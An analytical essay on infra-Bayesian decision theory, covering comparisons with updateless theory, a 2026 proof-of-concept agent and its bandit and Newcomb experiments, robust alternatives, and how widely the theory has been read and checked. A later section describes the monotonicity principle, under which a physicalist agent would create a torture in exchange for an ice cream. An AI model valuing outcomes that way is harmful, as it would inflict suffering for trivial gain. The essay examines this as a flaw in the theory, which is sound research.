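A reader of one introduction to the theory asked why, if Bayesians do badly with causal decision theory, they shouldn't use updateless decision theory instead. An updateless Bayesian does at least as well as an infra-Bayesian in every problem described here. It takes one box, pays the mugger and refuses the blackmailer. It also gets the million from a perfect predictor with transparent boxes, because it compares what each policy would earn and has no Murphy to make false predictions.

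Gelb compares infra-Bayesianism with functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theory that also gives the best answer in all these examples. In Gelb's view, infra-Bayesianism has the advantage of a rule precise enough to run as code in an agent that learns from its environment. This is a real advantage, because functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what its decision procedure implies but provides no method for calculating it.

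But one can make the Bayesian alternative precise too. Gelb defines a Newcomb-like problem as a function that takes a policy and the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. A Bayesian agent, which needs neither Murphy nor pseudocausality, could have a prior over a finite list of such functions and choose the policy that does best on average. If the true function is on the list and the problem repeats, the agent can learn it by trying different policies for long enough, so a Bayes-optimal policy will learn it as well.

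A Bayesian agent's weakness is that its hypotheses must include the true function. Updateless reasoning would reliably keep Bob out of his losing bets with Omega only if one of his hypotheses described the rule Omega uses to pick its questions. An infra-Bayesian agent can decline those bets without knowing that rule.

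## The first working agent and the simpler alternatives

For nearly six years after the first posts, published work on infra-Bayesian agents contained definitions and proofs but no working agent. The blog post *52. Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (2025) complains that leading researchers in the field were "bizarrely uninterested" in the details of implementation and kept to regret bounds, though this is one person's impression.

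In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation, and a workshop at that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted their paper. Their test problems are small enough to check by hand, so readers can see how much of the agent's behaviour comes from the theory and how much from the way its designers set up each problem.

### How the program chooses

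The program handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state, meaning the agent's actions never change the situation it faces next. Each belief is a set, which the program stores as a short list of corners, each with its scale and offset.

The designers can give hypotheses prior weights, which Aryal and colleagues call a classical mixture, or pool them in a single set without weights, which they call a Knightian mixture. The designers can also nest one kind inside the other. For example, an agent might have no probabilities for which of two worlds it is in, but an ordinary prior over the details of each.

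For a slot machine, the program stores only two numbers per lever, the pulls so far and the wins so far, because the order of the wins makes no difference. Suppose a hypothesis gives even odds that a lever pays 30% or 70% of the time. Seven wins in ten pulls then make the 70% rate about 30 times as likely as the 30% rate, since (0.7/0.3)⁴ ≈ 30.

At each step, the program calculates the worst case for each policy in a list, which includes randomised policies, and draws an action from the policy whose worst case is best. Kosoy explains in her thesis that a worst-case agent sometimes needs to randomise, although a Bayesian never does. Suppose the agent wins 1 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black. Either guess is worth 0 in the worst case, but an agent that guesses by flipping a fair coin wins half the time whatever the mix.

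Going through a list of policies works only for small problems. If each action's probability must be a multiple of 10%, there are 11 policies for two actions and 92,378 for ten.

### Two slot machines

The first experiment checks the code. An infra-Bayesian agent with only one distribution in its set should behave exactly like a Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues gave both agents the same list of possible payout rates, all equally likely, and ran them on four two-lever machines with the same random numbers. The agents' choices and regret matched exactly on all four.

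In the second experiment, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the right lever does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities before every round, perhaps to thwart the agent, so past results don't help predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the right lever because it guarantees an average reward of 0.4, while the left lever guarantees only 0.3.

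Each Bayesian agent in this experiment was certain of one extreme case. An agent certain that the left lever pays 0.7 and the right one 0.4 always pulls the left. If the true values are 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round compared with the better lever. The infra-Bayesian agent's largest possible loss is 0.3 a round, which occurs when the left lever pays 0.7 and the right one 0.4.

Few Bayesians would start out certain of an extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior, under which the levers pay 0.5 and 0.6 on average, would also choose the right lever. They argue that the intervals alone don't supply a prior, so a Bayesian has to add one and may choose badly. This is true, but in this example the most obvious prior works just as well as having none.

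The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have the lowest possible worst-case regret either. An agent that pulled the left lever at random 37.5% of the time would lose at most

0.625 × 0.3 = 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875

a round on average. It would pay for this with a weaker guarantee, since it might earn only 0.3625 a round instead of 0.4. Which agent did better depends on whether one cares more about guaranteed reward or about missed opportunities.

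Adversarial bandit algorithms, which are older, do well on both counts. As Kosoy notes, they can keep their total shortfall against the best single lever to roughly the square root of the product of the number of levers and the number of rounds. For two levers and a million rounds, this is about 1,400, or 0.0014 a round, leaving out a constant factor. Since the right lever always pays at least 0.4, such an algorithm secures nearly 0.4 a round. If the left lever keeps paying 0.7 while the right pays 0.4, it earns nearly 0.7.

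The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the right lever forever. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that the left lever's good results might be a lure. But the adversarial algorithm's guarantee also covers lures, as long as the mechanism sets the probabilities without access to the agent's current choice. With sharper laws, an infra-Bayesian agent could learn to use the left lever too, but Aryal and colleagues gave theirs only the two intervals.

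### Newcomb's problem with the rules supplied

In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The agent therefore earns an average of

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

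The agent should always take one box if α is above 0.55, because the last term is then positive, and always take both if α is below 0.55. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing earns $9 and two-boxing earns $2. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. The program chose the best policy across the range of accuracies, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the calculation.

However, the designers had given the program the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Once the accuracy is known, each policy has a single average reward, and Murphy has no choice to make. An updateless Bayesian with the same information would do the same calculation and get the same answer. The paper claims that the agent one-boxes "for the correct reason", unlike an evidential decision theorist, who misreads the causal structure. But the designers supplied that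 reason by writing the link between policy and prediction into the agent's model of the world.

A more revealing test would have told the agent only that α was between 0.5 and 0.9. One-boxing would then guarantee an expected payoff of at least $5, and two-boxing at least $2. Choosing between them with a fair coin would guarantee $5.50, because the expected payoff doesn't depend on α when p is one half. A worst-case agent with no other laws would therefore flip the coin. A Bayesian who considered every accuracy in the range equally likely would one-box and expect $7. If the predictor were in fact 90% accurate, the Bayesian would average $9 and the worst-case agent $5.50.

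Aryal and colleagues report that the program also found the best policies for Death in Damascus, an asymmetric version of it and a coordination game. Some of these policies are randomised, a case that the theorem for repeated Newcomb-like games does not cover. The program could find them because its list of policies included randomised ones.

### A lever with a trap

In the last experiment, the agent learns something while remaining uncertain in the Knightian sense. One of two levers gives a reward of 1 with 70% probability and the other with 30% probability, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 70% lever also occasionally subtracts 1,000 from the agent's reward. The reported results correspond to a 1% chance of this on each pull and a game of 100 rounds. The expected reward per pull in a risky world is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 for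 the 70% lever and 0.3 for the other, so each pull of the 70% lever adds 9.6 to the agent's regret.

All the agents had an ordinary prior over which lever was better. The Bayesian agents also assigned a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent combined the safe and risky worlds in a Knightian mixture. The "greedy" Bayesian agents picked the lever with the highest expected reward on the next pull.

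| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Aryal and colleagues also tested Bayesians that use Thompson sampling. These agents draw one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true. In mostly risky worlds, their median regret was 28.8 with the correct prior and 595.2 with the wrong one, so the extra exploration barely helped.

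The Bayesian with the wrong prior did so badly because it valued the better lever at about

0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6,

twice as much as the other. It went on pulling that lever until it lost 1,000, which proved that the world was risky, or until the game ended. For the infra-Bayesian agent, the worst case is always the risky world. It therefore behaves like a Bayesian who is sure the world is risky, which explains why its results match those of the Bayesian who expects 99%.

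The prior has to be very wrong to cause this failure. If the agent assigns the risky world probability a, it values the better lever at 0.7 − 10a, which is less than 0.3 whenever a is above 4%. A Bayesian that saw even a 10% chance of a trap would have avoided the better lever once it knew which one gave a reward more often.

Designers might well give a real danger a probability below 4%, so the experiment is plausible. But the infra-Bayesian agent also needed the risky world among its hypotheses. Its advantage is greatest when people can describe a danger but have little idea how likely it is. If nobody has thought of the danger, the agent is protected only if one of its hypotheses is broad enough to include it.

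In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent earns about 30 out of a possible 70 over the 100 rounds. It avoids the better lever, so it never gathers the evidence that might show there is no trap. Its regret keeps growing by 0.4 a round and would reach about 4,000 after 10,000 rounds. The paper acknowledges that its regret bounds remain linear. This is a much weaker result than the theorems establish for learnable classes, although those theorems measure regret against the best guaranteed payoff, not the best lever's payoff.

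The designers could have made the agent bolder by giving the two worlds weights, but it would then have been an ordinary Bayesian. So they still had to decide which possibilities the agent should weigh and which it should always guard against, which is much like choosing a prior.

A simpler credal-set method would also have passed this test. Suppose an agent keeps two priors, one certain that the world is safe and the other certain that it is risky. It updates each with Bayes' rule and rates each lever by the lower of the two resulting values. This agent too would avoid whichever lever seemed better. The offsets that infra-Bayesianism adds to a credal set mattered in the urn game, where the prize for a yellow ball affected the best bet on the other colours. None of the four experiments includes such a choice, so they don't show that the theory's own update rule improves an agent's decisions.

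### What other robust methods can and cannot do

Other researchers had already built agents that plan for the worst case over many steps. In a robust Markov decision process, such an agent can work backwards from the final step, choosing in each state the action whose worst outcome is best. Such methods date from at least 2005. The infra-Bayesian program cannot yet plan beyond a single step, but Aryal and colleagues say some of the work needed to extend it is under way.

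*Learning to be cautious* combines robust planning with neural networks. A group of networks represents the agent's uncertainty, and their disagreement indicates where it should be careful. The agent samples N possible worlds from its beliefs and prepares for the k worst. The final test is a driving task on a grid, where the agent must plan several steps ahead to be cautious. The paper also proves that, when the uncertainty is about rewards, the method is efficient and sound for tasks that continue indefinitely.

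This method would have helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior. Suppose it sampled ten worlds and prepared for the worst one. Even if it thought only 1% of worlds were risky, there would be a 9.6% chance that at least one of the ten was. It would value the better lever at

0.7 − 10 × 0.096 = −0.26

and choose the other. But the method needs a prior to sample from, and a small enough probability would still defeat it. At one in 10,000, ten samples would lower the lever's value only to about 0.69.

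Appel and Kosoy point out that most work on learning in robust decision processes assumes the agent trains on a central model and must then cope with anything within a certain distance of it. This suits a robot that learns in a simulator and then has to deal with slightly different friction in a real building, but the simulator must be accurate enough and the agent must be able to learn it exactly. Their infra-Bayesian learning theory promises an agent that instead learns directly from the real world which sets of probabilities hold, and the sets can have any convex shape.

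Another approach accepts an imperfect model and adds a term to the regret bound for how far the model is from reality. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires the model to be fairly good in every state. For example, a map might be excellent for the city but useless for the countryside, and its worst error would then make the bound uninformative even for an agent that rarely left the city. A law can describe the city precisely and leave the countryside unspecified, although the agent will then expect the worst whenever it has to go there.

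In adversarial reinforcement learning, the environment can change between episodes, and researchers usually compare the agent with the best policy in hindsight. Earlier work had proved that, for some robust decision processes, regret measured this way must grow exponentially with episode length. Appel and Kosoy avoid this exponential growth by comparing the agent with the best guarantee instead. Part of the improvement comes from this standard being easier to meet.

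A medical example in Kosoy's thesis shows what the agent gains. Each month a doctor sets the doses of several drugs for a patient with three symptoms. The chance of the first symptom depends on the doses and on a constant that differs from patient to patient. The second is hard to predict and may depend on the patient's whole history. The chance of the third depends on the doses and on which of the other two are present, with a separate constant for each of the four combinations. The algorithm can learn all five constants while guarding against the worst behaviour of the second symptom.

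Standard bandit methods fail here for the same reasons as in the traffic-light example. An ordinary credal set can represent the doctor's ignorance about the second symptom, but the usual decision rule takes the set as given, so it provides neither a method for finding the patient's five constants nor a bound on how long the search will take.

Infra-Bayesian methods can also improve on adversarial ones in some small problems. In a repeated game where the agent sees its opponent's moves but has to learn the payoffs, a standard adversarial algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Kosoy's logarithmic bound, which holds only when there is a clear gap between good and bad strategies, also applies to this game. For a million rounds, the square root is 1,000 and the logarithm is about 14, although large constants could cancel the difference in practice.

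Partial descriptions could also help with problems that are too large to model in full. Suppose a robot slips on 1% of its steps on dry floors and 10% on wet ones. A designer could merge dry and wet corridors into one state in which the chance of slipping is anywhere from 1% to 10%. Any result the robot can guarantee in the smaller model also holds in the real building. The drawback is that the robot must treat every dry floor as if it might be wet.

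The May 2026 experiments test none of these advantages. The program has a small, fixed set of hypotheses and no states to merge, and the experiments did not require it to learn which of many credal sets was true. So far, only theorems support preferring infra-Bayesianism to other robust methods, and someone who wants a cautious agent today would do better with one of those methods.

### Could it work with language models?

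In a forum discussion about preparing for very rapid AI progress, one researcher suggested developing a safer technology that companies could switch to if their current systems showed signs of misalignment. One option was to scale up infra-Bayesianism, which would combine an existing theory with a "totally groundbreaking implementation".

A commenter thought that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would look much less exotic, and would probably be a change to the training objective or optimiser during reinforcement learning, or to the software around the model, that encouraged the system to be conservative in unfamiliar situations. The commenter argued that language models already learn to find patterns in their input during initial training, and could not see what infra-Bayesianism would add to pure prediction. They also doubted that theorems about environments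 without traps were very relevant to making a language-model agent safe.

In one such change, three models might estimate how good an action is, and training would reward the system according to the lowest estimate. If the models gave a bold action 9, 8 and 1, and a careful one 6, 6 and 5, the bold action would have the higher average (6 against 5.67), but training would reward the careful one more because its lowest estimate is 5 rather than 1. This would be simple to add to existing training, but hard to tell apart from other robust methods, and the commenter expected few of the infra-Bayesian theorems to carry over to it.

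Kosoy replied that she didn't usually consider a safer language-model agent a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess was still Physicalist Superimitation, her proposed design for an AI that learns its user's values. She wanted a rigorous theory of agents first, because she thought no one could be confident about which approaches were promising without one. She also declined to speculate in public about rough implementations of infra-Bayesianism, since she thought the ideas might be dangerous if they spread. This may be prudent, but it means outsiders can't judge whether she has a practical route in mind.

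The commenter agreed that the language-model route would probably fail. They had been asking what could compete within about two years, and didn't expect transparent Bayesian methods to match large neural networks at predicting language that soon. Kosoy thought that no method was likely to reduce the danger noticeably in two years, but that the time left was more likely than not over 15 years. It makes sense to finish the theory before choosing a design if there are 15 years left, but if there are only two, a crude form of pessimism might be the only usable option. Another participant suggested that even an unfinished theory could be valuable on a short timescale, because people could give it to future AI systems to develop further.

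The researcher who had started the discussion thought the commenter lacked imagination. The researcher suggested that neural networks close to current designs might learn an explicit model of the world and plan with it, instead of learning from rewards for whole chains of reasoning. Such networks could be easier to inspect, though the researcher called the idea "super speculative". The approach would suit infra-Bayesianism better than changing the training objective, because a law needs a model of the world to constrain. The commenter replied that it would be very hard for such a system to catch up with language models.

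Worst-case reasoning would cause a further problem for any system that learned its goals from people. In another discussion, a commenter pointed out that which utility function leads to good behaviour depends on how the agent makes decisions. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 10% and 50%, and a person values a dry picnic at 1, a wet one at −2 and staying at home at 0. If the person treats the chance as 30%, the picnic is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so they go. A worst-case agent with the same values would assume a 50% chance, value the picnic at −0.5 and stay at home. It would go only if it valued a wet picnic above −1. An infra-Bayesian system that assumed people reason as it does would therefore conclude that this person minds the rain much less than they do.

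## Whether the difficulty limits scrutiny and use

People who call infra-Bayesianism too difficult usually mean that the posts are hard to read and that, as a result, few people have checked them or use the theory. Nearly everyone, including Appel and Kosoy, agrees that the posts are hard to read. The claims about checking and use need separate evidence, because a hard theory can still be well checked, and a theory can be ignored for reasons other than difficulty.

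### Who has managed to read it

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who published a guide to the posts in January 2021, found them "really dense". He thought Appel and Kosoy explained the intuition behind each idea well, and he attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the theory and to links to earlier research that they left implicit or mentioned only briefly. He had trouble keeping up even while consulting Wikipedia pages on measure theory and functional analysis. The mathematics became far simpler once he assumed a finite number of outcomes, but he still wasn't sure he had understood every proof and result.

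By March 2022, the theory's difficulty had led Abram Demski to advertise a job explaining it (*Job Offering*, 2022). He considered the theory very promising, but several people had told him they "bounced off" the existing posts, and he was tempted to conclude that almost everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and returned to his notes more than once, but still wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas in his own research.

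The replies suggest that mathematical training wasn't enough either. A mathematician who had once been excited about rigorous alignment work had also given up on the posts, and couldn't judge whether the theory was worth learning without already knowing it. Another reader still couldn't say in words what an "inframeasure" was. Somebody answered that an infradistribution is mostly a set of probability distributions with a good update rule, but had forgotten why one can't just update every distribution in the set. Kosoy explained that the agent would then abandon its own plans. The urn example shows this with a little arithmetic, so the original presentation seems to have made one of the theory's simplest ideas hard to find.

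According to Matolcsi, Kosoy believed that only three people fully understood the 2020 sequence, two of whom were presumably Kosoy and Appel. People can use a theory without mastering every proof, but if only one outsider fully understands this one, everyone else is relying heavily on Kosoy and Appel to have been careful.

Appel and Kosoy no longer recommend the 2020 posts as an introduction, because the notation is obsolete and they didn't write the posts with teaching in mind. They add that some of the results appear nowhere else, so anyone who needs them still has to read the posts. The physicalist extension is even harder. Matolcsi, a trained mathematician, found it a huge struggle to calculate even the simplest toy example.

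### Six years of explanations

Daniel Filan's 2021 interview with Kosoy on AXRP was an early attempt to make the theory easier to understand. One reader told Demski it was probably the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared Demski's advertisement on a forum for category theorists, explaining that AI safety had a few advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could follow. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who then produced something, and received the one-word reply "Yes".

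Appel was meanwhile writing a textbook that he planned to keep updating. He thought its exercises were the best way to learn the theory, because readers could reinvent much of it by doing them. But he couldn't tell how hard the exercises were until someone had worked through all of them, and he got little feedback. He kept them private for a while and sent people links one at a time. The first part came out in September 2022, the same month as a video series for beginners.

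*Infra-Bayesianism*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, lists scores and comment counts as of May 2026. The video series had 140 points, Demski's advertisement 130, and Appel and Kosoy's introduction 111. Forum readers evidently wanted to understand the theory, or at least to have it explained. But voting takes little effort, and the video series had only six comments.

In March 2023 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and he announced the result in May. In between, Matolcsi published a non-technical explanation that takes nine minutes to read. Game theory is a natural choice because the agent and Murphy are like players in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists may also already have results that are useful for infra-Bayesianism. For example, Kosoy had pointed out in reply to Demski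 that a 2020 paper by Tian and others, ostensibly about learning to play such games, can be read as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian decision processes.

*Untangling Infrabayesianism* (Lorxus, 2023) attempts a fuller treatment, with about 12,000 words and a lot of mathematics. A commenter replied that people first needed a single page, because nobody would start on something so long without knowing what the theory promised. Another commenter then wrote most of that page in the discussion, using the example of someone who refuses to bet either way on rain unless the odds are generous. Improvements to the theory can also make existing explanations out of date, and Lorxus wasn't sure a rewrite still made sense because the foundations had "changed a bunch".

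Gelb's sequence appeared between May and December 2025. Its five main posts take about 80 minutes to read, and the separate proofs another 24. The proofs for the 2020 posts take more than two and a half hours. Besides explaining the theory, Gelb's sequence presents the new theorem about repeated Newcomb-like games in its last post.

### How much checking there has been

The comment counts for the original posts fall quickly as the mathematics gets harder:

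| Post | Reading time | Comments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Introduction | 14 minutes | 62 |
| Basic Inframeasure Theory | 29 minutes | 20 |
| Belief Functions and Decision Theory | 39 minutes | 7 |
| Less Basic Inframeasure Theory | 61 minutes | 1 |
| Five proof posts from 2020, together | 153 minutes | 0 |

The proof posts for physicalism and for Gelb's sequence have no comments either. This may mean that hardly anyone read the proofs, but comments are a poor measure of how many people checked them. A reader who finds a proof correct has nothing to report, and one who finds a mistake may send a private message. Appel also invited readers to go through the posts as a group on a chat server, where their questions would not appear on the forum.

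A large number of comments is not good evidence that the mathematics has been checked. Many of those under the introduction discuss how the agent should behave, such as whether it would worry about meteors, rather than the mathematics. Respect for difficult mathematics can also make a theory popular even if few people have tested it. One reviewer called the sequence their favourite work of 2020 on the foundations of agency, "without actually understanding it". *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* calls engaging with Kosoy's work "a rite of passage" in AI safety, but warns that complexity alone is not a sign of quality.

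Peer review is better evidence, because experts outside the project had reason to look at the claims in the 2025 conference paper on robust decision making, in Kosoy's thesis and in the workshop paper on the first working agent. But referees rarely have time to check every line of a long proof, and their approval of one paper is not evidence for the theorems in another. Someone could also write out the long proofs from 2020 for a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step. This would remove most of the doubt about whether the theorems follow from the definitions, but not about whether the definitions are the right ones.

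Published corrections have come from the researchers themselves, people close to them, and outside readers, who have caught smaller slips. Appel and Kosoy began their joint work by trying to write up Kosoy's earlier posts on incomplete models, found that the details "didn't really work", and replaced them. When Kosoy wrongly described how a physicalist agent would behave in Newcomb-like problems, her husband, Marcus Ogren, noticed the mistake and she publicly corrected it. An outside reader questioned Lorxus's statement that no reasonable σ-algebra (a collection of sets that can be assigned probabilities) could contain every subset of a space. The collection of all subsets is always a σ-algebra, but on a continuous space one can't define ordinary length consistently for all of them.

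In 2020 Appel and Kosoy wrote that they had found no good way to update a set of environments and had to go further. By March 2022 Kosoy was pointing readers to a rule equivalent to theirs that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published in 1993. The earlier publication did not affect the theorems, but if more specialists in decision theory had read the work, one might have recognised the rule at once and saved Appel and Kosoy some effort.

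### The monotonicity principle as a test

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a more direct test of outside scrutiny because it has a consequence that almost nobody wants. Under the monotonicity principle, a physicalist agent acts as if no event had negative value, so it would create a hell in return for an ice cream.

The principle comes from how physicalism decides which computations the universe runs. Take the computation 7 × 9, and suppose for simplicity that the answer could only be 63 or 42. If someone works it out on a calculator, the history of the world depends on the answer, and a history with 63 on the display fits only one of the two. If nobody ever works it out, history would have been the same either way. Physicalism therefore describes a history by the set of answers that fit it:

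{63}: the computation has run

{63, 42}: the computation has not run.

A function called the bridge transform turns the agent's beliefs about physics and mathematics into beliefs about these sets. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) introduced a version in which, whenever the transform allows the set {63, 42}, it also allows a smaller set such as {63}. The agent can therefore never be certain that a computation hasn't run, though it can be certain that one has.

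Kosoy gave the reason in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent's description of the world might always be a coarse version of a more detailed one, and the extra detail might contain more computations. For all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields encodes many suffering people.

Suppose a certain torture has a value of −100 and an ice cream a value of 1. Physicalism counts a computation once, however many times the universe runs it. If the agent refuses to create the torture, Murphy can still run it somewhere out of sight, and he won't supply the ice cream. The agent's two options are therefore worth

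refuse: −100

accept: −100 + 1 = −99.

It accepts. Preventing something bad never improves the worst case, while producing something good does.

In April 2023 Matolcsi argued that the problem isn't confined to physicalism. He added one moral assumption, that torturing n identical copies of a person is less than n times as bad as torturing one. For example, it might be √n times as bad. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about anything it has no information on, such as the inside of quarks, so it might assume that a trillion copies are already suffering there. Torturing one more would then add a cost of only

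100 × (√(10¹² + 1) − √10¹²) ≈ 0.00005,

which is much less than the value of the ice cream. The ice cream keeps its full value, because Murphy wouldn't hide any ice creams in the quarks. Matolcsi noted that the agent would refuse if n copies were n times as bad, since one more would then always cost 100. But he finds that view of copies less plausible, and physicalism would need reworking to adopt it.

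Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent can also have a law that rules this out. Suppose the agent counts copies as before, and gives weight w to a law under which anything might be hidden and the remaining weight to a law under which nothing is. Accepting is worth −99 under both laws. Refusing is worth −100 under the first law and 0 under the second, which averages to −100w, so the agent refuses whenever w is below 99%. Matolcsi's argument therefore applies only to an agent that gives nearly all its weight to laws that allow hidden copies. In the 2021 version of physicalism, no choice of weights could avoid the problem, because the bridge transform allowed hidden copies in every hypothesis.

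About a year after physicalism was published, Kosoy called its conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. Physicalism was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains that agent.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a "conservative" bridge transform that removes the principle. Roughly, the transform starts from the sets that fit the agent's beliefs and keeps the largest ones, in which the fewest computations run. If nothing the agent believes connects its world to 7 × 9, the agent now concludes that nobody has worked out the answer. The agent can likewise be sure that a torture isn't happening, which gives it a reason to keep the torture from happening.

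Ogren acknowledges a drawback in a footnote. Narrowing one's beliefs should rule out possibilities without adding any. But under the new transform, an agent that knows nothing about either the answer or the physical world is certain that the computation hasn't run, so its complete ignorance in effect becomes confidence that mathematics and physics are unconnected. If it then narrows its beliefs to the single answer 63, it becomes certain that the computation has run, a possibility it had excluded. It is hard to say how much this matters until someone works out how physicalist agents learn, which Ogren considers the biggest gap left in the theory.

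The change may also affect earlier applications. Kosoy had described to Filan an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which the universe measures every quantity but nothing fixes how the results are correlated. She used the monotonicity principle to argue that the worst case is the one with the fewest computations, and that this yields the usual predictions. Someone now has to check whether the argument still holds without the principle.

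Kosoy and Appel discussed the problem at length in 2021, so outsiders did not discover it. One reader of their post understood only that the principle was important and problematic, and asked for an explanation without symbols. Matolcsi's criticism was useful because it forced Kosoy to say which assumption was responsible, but he had already spent three months studying the theory with her help. The repair took more than three years, and Ogren credits Kosoy with all the mathematics.

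Matolcsi also didn't need to find a mistake in a proof. Anyone who hears about the hell and the ice cream can see that something is wrong, even if they can't follow the derivation. A false step in a 46-minute proof post would be much harder to spot, and the monotonicity episode gives little reason to think outsiders would have spotted one.

### Who uses the theory

The forum index lists about 70 posts, written by more than 20 people besides Appel and Kosoy. Many of them explain the theory or argue about it, but far fewer apply it. Some of the applications depended on Kosoy. In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Yegreg (2024) worked out the quantum interpretation in detail, but the project began with a question from Kosoy, who also supplied several of the core ideas and acted as mentor. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 is the clearest example of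 other people applying the theory.

Nearly 50 forum posts and comments link to the 2020 introduction. They include career advice, job advertisements and prize announcements, so a link shows that somebody had heard of the theory, but not necessarily that they used it. The mathematicians' wiki nLab has an entry called *infra-Bayesianism*, dated May 2023, but it is only a few sentences long. Academic citations would be a better measure than links, but they would also miss some of the influence of a theory that developed on a forum.

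Demski's experience is the best evidence that the theory's difficulty has reduced its use. He liked the theory, had studied it several times and wanted to apply it in his own research. He still couldn't do so with confidence. The same has probably happened to others who never wrote about it.

Factors other than difficulty could explain the limited scrutiny and use. Matolcsi noted that basically only two people had worked on the theory for its first few years, and he thought their output was impressive for such a small group. New tools also spread slowly. A commenter on Demski's advertisement compared infra-Bayesianism to Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which existed in the 1980s but took decades to become widely understood. And some people who could learn the theory choose not to. Matolcsi advised newcomers to try their own approach to its problems before reading Kosoy's, and the mathematician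 who replied to Demski doubted that the effort would be worthwhile. Filan had heard from many people who were putting off reading the posts because they seemed mathematical and the benefit was unclear.

Gelb's sequence is far easier than the original, so it should have brought in many new readers if difficulty were the main obstacle. By May 2026 its five main posts had 13 comments in total, fewer than "Basic Inframeasure Theory" alone. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the theory was no longer news in 2025 and clear posts leave readers with fewer questions. But it suggests that many people need a reason to learn the theory as well as an easier way to do it. A January 2025 announcement of an online course in learning theory drew 33 comments, so some people are at least willing to study the background.

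### Other routes to the same ideas

Supporters can answer that the theory is difficult because it is deep. One sign of depth is that people who start from different problems arrive at the same mathematics. For example, *Infra-Bayesianism* lists an April 2025 post by Cole Wyeth titled "I 'invented' semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory".

A semimeasure assigns probabilities that may total less than 1, as Solomonoff's predictor does before normalisation. Suppose the predictor gives the next bit a probability of 0.5 of being 0 and 0.3 of being 1. The remaining 0.2 could belong to either outcome, so one can read the semimeasure as a credal set containing every distribution that gives 0 a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. A worst-case agent would assign a value of 0.3 to a bet that pays 1 if the next bit is 1. Someone trying only to make sense of the missing probability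 could easily arrive at Knightian uncertainty.

This counts in favour of credal sets, but they already had decades of support from statisticians and economists. It is weaker evidence about what Kosoy and Appel added. Wyeth also wasn't a complete outsider, since Ogren thanks him for reading a draft of the post on physicalism, which came out the day before Wyeth's own post.

Appel sees another sign of depth in the Nirvana trick. In a later review of the 2020 posts, he wrote that it began as a "weird hack that happens to work" but followed directly once he made the mathematics as elegant as possible. Ogren similarly argues that physicalism answers several questions it wasn't designed for, such as how an agent can value things it never observes. Matolcsi agreed that a theory's success with an unrelated problem is a good sign, though he rejected physicalism as a whole. But Appel and Ogren are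 both close to the project, and people who have worked with a theory for years tend to notice its connections more easily than they notice its gaps.

The update rule is a better example than any of these, because Gilboa and Schmeidler reached it while studying how people choose when they don't know the odds. Two groups with very different aims arrived at equivalent rules, so the rule probably captures something important about keeping to a plan under Knightian uncertainty. Gilboa and Schmeidler described beliefs as rankings of actions, without the sets of measures or the duality theorem that make the 2020 posts hard to read. Kosoy thinks her formulation has some advantages over theirs, but a newcomer could understand the rule without it.
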